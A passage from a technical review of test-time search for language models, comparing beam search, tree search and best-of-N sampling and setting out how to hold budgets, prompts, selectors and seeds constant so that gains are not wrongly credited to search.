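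Quamar and colleagues' results are encouraging for alignment in the narrower sense. On two sets of prompts designed to test harmlessness, their blockwise search had a higher win rate against ordinary responses than best-of-30 did, by 1 to 14 percentage points across eight models. The search was allowed as much compute as 30 complete responses, so these results don't show how well it works with enough compute for only one or two.

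Methods with the same total budget can also split it differently between breadth and depth. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) varied this split and found that none was best in every case. Longer chains of refinement helped mainly when the search had already found a promising direction.

### How large a pool the scorer can handle

Dalal and colleagues offer an explanation for why wider beam search sometimes fails. Their beam search keeps k unfinished responses and writes k continuations of each, so it chooses from n = k² candidates at every step. They assume that one candidate is correct and the others are equally wrong. They model each candidate's score as its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation, σ, for every candidate.

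The correct candidate's quality is higher by a gap Δ, but it gets only one draw of noise. The wrong candidates get n − 1 draws, and only the luckiest has to outscore the correct one. For a large pool, the luckiest wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from noise. Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

| Gap divided by noise | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
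|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Since the limit grows exponentially with the square of the ratio, a modest improvement in the scorer permits a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues predict that search will do worse than a single sample beyond this limit, but this does not follow from their assumptions. In a pool of 16 with one correct candidate, a random choice is right 6% of the time. If the gap equals the noise, the highest-scoring candidate is right about 26% of the time, even though the formula puts the limit below three candidates. Independent noise makes selection less effective, but not worse than chance. Search does worse than a single sample only if the scorer tends to give wrong candidates higher scores, as perplexity might if the model's mistakes are more predictable than its correct steps.

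The baseline in their experiment is beam search of width 1, which is effectively an ordinary response sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the change in success rate from width 1 to width 4, in percentage points.

| Model | Perplexity as scorer | Process reward model as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

With the process reward model, every width above 1 beat the baseline for all three models, and width 2 provided more than half of each model's gain. The declines with perplexity are less certain. They are at most 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent, so the experiment is stronger evidence that perplexity didn't help than that it did harm.

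Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing width 2 with width 1 on a small validation set before trying anything wider. A loss at a low budget is informative because a scorer that can't choose well from four candidates is unlikely to do better with sixteen. But the validation set may have to be fairly large. The smallest gain at width 2 was 2.1 points, and detecting a difference that small takes about 3,600 prompts by the earlier formula.

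Checking the margin between the top two scores is an easier way to spot unreliable selections. In 44% of 2,770 selections on biology questions, the top two perplexity scores were less than 0.1 apart, so the choice was close to random. Small margins are not always a problem, since two candidates can be equally good.

### When search needs far fewer samples than best-of-N

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time if the earlier steps are right. A complete response is then correct only 1.2% of the time, and best-of-2 with a perfect selector succeeds 2.3% of the time. A search that generates two versions of each step, and always keeps a correct one if there is one, produces about as much text as best-of-2. It gets each step right 96% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 44% of the time. If the scorer picks the correct version only 80% of the time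 when exactly one is correct, the search still succeeds 11% of the time.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a theory in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. They measure difficulty with the coverage coefficient introduced earlier, which here is one divided by the probability of the correct response. The coefficient for the whole response is the product of the coefficients for its steps, which is 1.25<sup>20</sup> ≈ 87 in the example and would be about 7,500 with 40 steps. The number of samples that best-of-N needs can therefore grow exponentially with length. In their theory, the computation that beam search needs depends on the most difficult step and grows only polynomially with length.

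In the setting He and colleagues study, each step is one token. The search estimates the probability of each next token by sampling, keeps the most probable unfinished responses, and applies a reward model only to finished ones. This works only if, at every point in the response, the correct opening is more probable than every other opening of the same length. A model that usually starts with a wrong approach violates this condition. They prove that without the condition, beam search of width 1 loses the correct response at least three quarters of the time on some problems, however many samples it takes.

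Ordinary beam search can fail even when the condition holds, because improbable tokens are sometimes sampled by chance and push out the correct one. If each correct token has a coverage coefficient of C, ordinary beam search in some cases loses the correct response at least half the time with up to C²/16 samples per unfinished response. The proposed version discards tokens that appear too rarely in the sample, and the number of samples it needs is nearly proportional to C.

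The guarantee requires at least 96 next-token samples for every unfinished response at every step, so it does not cover a method with one or two queries. Search also does not remove the reward model's errors. The theorem allows a loss of 2√(C̄ε²) from them, where C̄ is the coverage for the whole response and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. With C̄ = 87 and ε² = 0.01, the value in the paper's simulations, this is nearly 1.9, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1. A variant that returns the most probable finished response avoids this term.

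Best-of-N can need fewer samples when responses are short and each step is easy. If the model gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, a single response is correct 82% of the time, and best-of-2 with a perfect selector reaches 97%. In the paper's simulations, beam search likewise had its largest advantage when a single response succeeded 1% of the time, and a much smaller one when it succeeded 30% of the time.

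### Replaying a run at a smaller budget

Any two of 32 stored independent responses are a valid run of best-of-2. But the queries of an adaptive search have a fixed order, because the third query depends on what the first two returned. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites evidence that treating these queries as independent draws substantially overestimates the chance of success within three attempts.

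Keeping the original order doesn't always solve the problem. The budget-guided search of Miyamoto and colleagues multiplies its exploration bonus by the share of the budget that remains. After 9,000 tokens, this share is 70% in a run limited to 30,000 tokens, but 10% in a run limited to 10,000. The longer run is still opening new branches at that point, while the shorter one is finishing its answers. Cutting the longer run off at 10,000 tokens would therefore give a misleading result for the smaller budget.

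For some adaptive searches, an evaluator can get low-budget results from a stored run with a larger budget. When ordinary MCTS uses the budget only to decide when to stop, its early steps are the same under any limit. An evaluator who has stored every step can then stop the replay early and apply the final selection rule. But developers often choose the width, depth or number of rounds to suit the total budget, and then the evaluator needs fresh runs at each budget.

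*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, estimates the whole budget curve for independent retries from 640 pooled proofs per problem. For adaptive repair, it uses ten complete runs per problem and counts how many had found a proof by each attempt. With only ten independent runs, the adaptive curve is much less precise for each problem.

### A tree search that did not search

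Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* how easily improvements with other causes can be credited to search. They used DisasterBench, a test in which a model plans the response to a disaster as a workflow of calls to 26 specialised tools, such as flood mapping. Each tool takes its inputs from the task or from an earlier tool. A workflow counts as correct only if it exactly matches an expert-checked reference.

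Every method sent GPT-4o-mini about 30 requests on each of 183 tasks, and the most common candidate workflow became the final answer. The table gives the number of tasks with at least one correct candidate and the number with a correct final answer.

| Method | Correct workflow found | Correct workflow selected | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain independent sampling | 139 | 121 | 238,000 |
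| Tree search | 153 | 131 | 242,000 |
| Independent sampling with the tree's prompt | 154 | 129 | 242,000 |
| Tree search with five operations | 146 | 123 | 239,000 |

In the first two rows, tree search found correct workflows on 14 more tasks than plain sampling for almost the same number of tokens, but the two methods used different prompts. When Chen and colleagues gave plain sampling the tree search's prompt, it found correct workflows on 154 tasks, 15 more than with its original prompt (p = 0.0015) and one more than tree search.

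Chen and colleagues took an existing MCTS program and switched off four of its five operations. The remaining one sent the same prompt 32 times and stored each complete workflow as a separate leaf of the tree. This was not really a search, because no request used the result of an earlier one.

The advantage of the tree search's prompt did not appear with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. Plain sampling found correct workflows on 159 and 162 tasks in two runs, the tree search on 162 and 157, and plain sampling with the tree search's prompt on 160. Even with GPT-4o-mini, the size of the advantage depended on how the researchers cleaned up the output format. Before they applied the same clean-up to both methods, the tree search led plain sampling by only 6 tasks, 145 to 139.

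More samples mainly helped find correct workflows, not select them. With eight responses, the GPT-4o-mini tree search found correct workflows on 143 tasks and selected them on 131. With 32, it found them on 153 and still selected them on 131. Plain sampling selected correct workflows on 118 tasks with one response and 121 with 32. On Qwen3.5-9B, the number of tasks where plain sampling found a correct candidate rose from 107 to 159, but the number with a correct final answer stayed between 124 and 129 from four responses onwards.

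Voting failed because the model often repeated the same mistake. On one task, a workflow that used the wrong damage assessment tool got 22 votes, while the correct one got two. In 60 sampled tasks where voting failed, 57 of the winning workflows had a real error in the choice of tools or the flow of information, and the other three differed only in the order of independent steps. Chen and colleagues also tried a model that read the tool specifications and chose among the top three workflows. Across nine sets of results, it corrected 90 mistakes but overturned 175 correct choices.

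With a perfect selector, the GPT-4o-mini tree search would have solved 22 more tasks. The final answers from tree search and plain sampling differed by 10 tasks, which could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

The version with five operations was a real adaptive search because it could build on its earlier results. It did not differ significantly from plain sampling on GPT-4o-mini. In the two runs on Qwen3.5-9B, it found correct workflows on 12 and 15 fewer tasks than plain sampling did. A wider version used 54% more tokens and found correct workflows on only three more tasks.

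A further pilot on 40 tasks compared reward-guided branch selection with random branch selection and plain sampling, at about a million tokens per task. Guided selection produced 31 correct final answers, random selection 29 and plain sampling 32. Chen and colleagues don't conclude from this that adaptive search is ineffective. A test this small would usually miss a difference of less than about 18 percentage points. Nearly a third of the guided search rounds reached no new part of the tree, so a better implementation might do more with the same budget.

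### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

An evaluator should test an independent sampler with the search's prompt, as Chen and colleagues did, before attributing a gain to search. A one-query run is another check, because a lead at N = 1 can't come from search.

*Mastermind* (2026), a study of AI agents that reproduce software vulnerabilities, shows why first-attempt results are useful. Its full method combines a trained planner with a sequence of attempts in which the agent learns from earlier failures. With GPT-5.5, it solved 47.0% of 200 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 23.5% for independent sampling. By the eighth attempt, the rates were 84.5% and 63.0%. The full method already led by 23.5 points on the first attempt, when the agent had no failures to learn from, so much of its advantage comes from the planner.

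A fair comparison also needs the same selector for both methods. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with chains in which the model sees one or more of its previous answers. The first comparison used voting or best-of-N for the independent answers but took the last answer from each chain. On programming problems, applying best-of-N to the chains narrowed the gap, because some chains had replaced a correct program with a wrong one, but the independent answers still did better.

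Token counts should come from what the system did, because a configuration file can be misleading. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the five-operation search sent GPT-4o-mini 5,082 requests for several responses each, and the service returned only one response every time. The researchers also once estimated that a combined set of candidates used 232,000 tokens per task, but they had counted only the candidates they kept. The runs that produced the set had used 414,000 tokens per task. In their work on latency, Huang and colleagues found that beam search was the most accurate method they tested but used far more tokens and time than the others.

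Methods that use the same number of tokens can differ in price. In the sampling runs that used the tree's prompt on GPT-4o-mini, about 94% of the tokens were input, mostly the same long prompt sent 32 times. If a provider charged less for repeated input, these runs would be much cheaper than a search whose prompts keep changing.

Every method should handle random seeds the same way. When Chen and colleagues sent the same seed with every request, plain sampling produced an average of 2.0 different responses per task instead of 4.0. A fixed seed has much less effect on a search that changes its prompt between requests, so it could give that search an unfair advantage.

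Finally, unless the search ignores its limit, the evaluator should run it afresh at each budget.

### A second query with and without the first result

The smallest adaptive search makes two queries, and the second uses the result of the first. *DeFAb* (2026) describes a controlled test of whether feedback helps. Both versions of the method produce a proposal and one revision, with the same output limits, prompt style and rule for choosing the final answer. Only one version includes a checker's account of the first proposal's consequences in the revision prompt.

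A third version should draw a fresh response to the original prompt, which is ordinary best-of-2. Without it, a test could show that feedback improves revision but not whether starting again works better. All three versions can share the same first response to reduce noise.

If an exact check is available and the method keeps a correct first answer, the second query matters only after a failure. The gain from an informed second query over a fresh one is then

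(1 − p) × (s<sub>informed</sub> − s<sub>fresh</sub>)

where p is the success rate of the first query, and the two s terms are the success rates of the second query on prompts where the first failed.

*Mastermind* also tested a simpler method that passes on the results of failed attempts but has no trained planner. With GPT-5.5, this method solved 50.0% of the tasks within two attempts, compared with 38.5% for independent sampling. If both methods solved 23.5% on the first attempt, then on the second attempt the simpler method solved 35% of the remaining tasks and independent sampling solved 20%. Detecting this 15-point difference takes about 90 prompts when the methods share first responses, while detecting a 5-point difference would take about 700.

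Other experiments found that a fresh attempt worked better. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems. After a failure, the model got real feedback on its program, placebo feedback, or only the original problem. After eight attempts, real feedback had no detectable advantage over the placebo at any size. For the two smaller models, seeing the failed program with the placebo lowered the success rate by 6 to 7 points compared with starting again.

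In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, a Qwen model scored 46 when the prompt said only that the previous proof had failed. It scored 23 when the prompt contained the failed proof, and 28 when it contained both the proof and the checker's error messages. A DeepSeek model scored 32, 8 and 11 with the same three prompts. The error messages helped a little, but not enough to make up for the harm from showing the failed proof.

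Gu and colleagues' explanation, that models tend to copy what they have just seen, is plausible. On programming problems, the average similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers rose from 0.88 to 0.96 when it could see its previous answer, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code did not lower accuracy, so the longer prompt was not the cause. The chains caught up with independent sampling for two of three models when the feedback included error messages from the hidden tests as well as the public ones. But the hidden tests also graded the answers, and a deployed system would rarely have feedback that good.

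*The Sequential Edge* (2025) found the opposite on difficult science questions, where sequential refinement beat parallel voting by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The small budgets may have favoured refinement, because parallel voting divides the tokens among several shorter answers. Together, the experiments suggest that the value of seeing a failure depends on the model, the task and the quality of the feedback, so an evaluator should run the test on the system being evaluated.

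The informed query also can't be sent until the first response is finished, and the model has to process that response as input. Adding 200 tokens of feedback would raise the cost of the second query from the earlier 4.4 cents to about 5.4.

A two-query test covers only one step of a search. It can't show whether the method chooses well among several branches, returns to an earlier one when the current line fails, or combines what it has learned from many attempts. It also can't show when more attempts stop helping. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, the models had made about half of their achievable improvement by the second attempt and had almost nothing left to gain by the seventh.

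In other tasks, most of the benefit comes from later queries. Suppose the task is to find a number from 1 to 16. An adaptive method uses feedback after each guess on whether the number is higher or lower, while an independent method guesses at random every time.

| Guesses allowed | Independent guesses | Guesses with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 19% |
| 3 | 18% | 44% |
| 4 | 23% | 94% |

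With two guesses, feedback adds less than 7 percentage points, which a small test could easily miss. With four, it adds 71.
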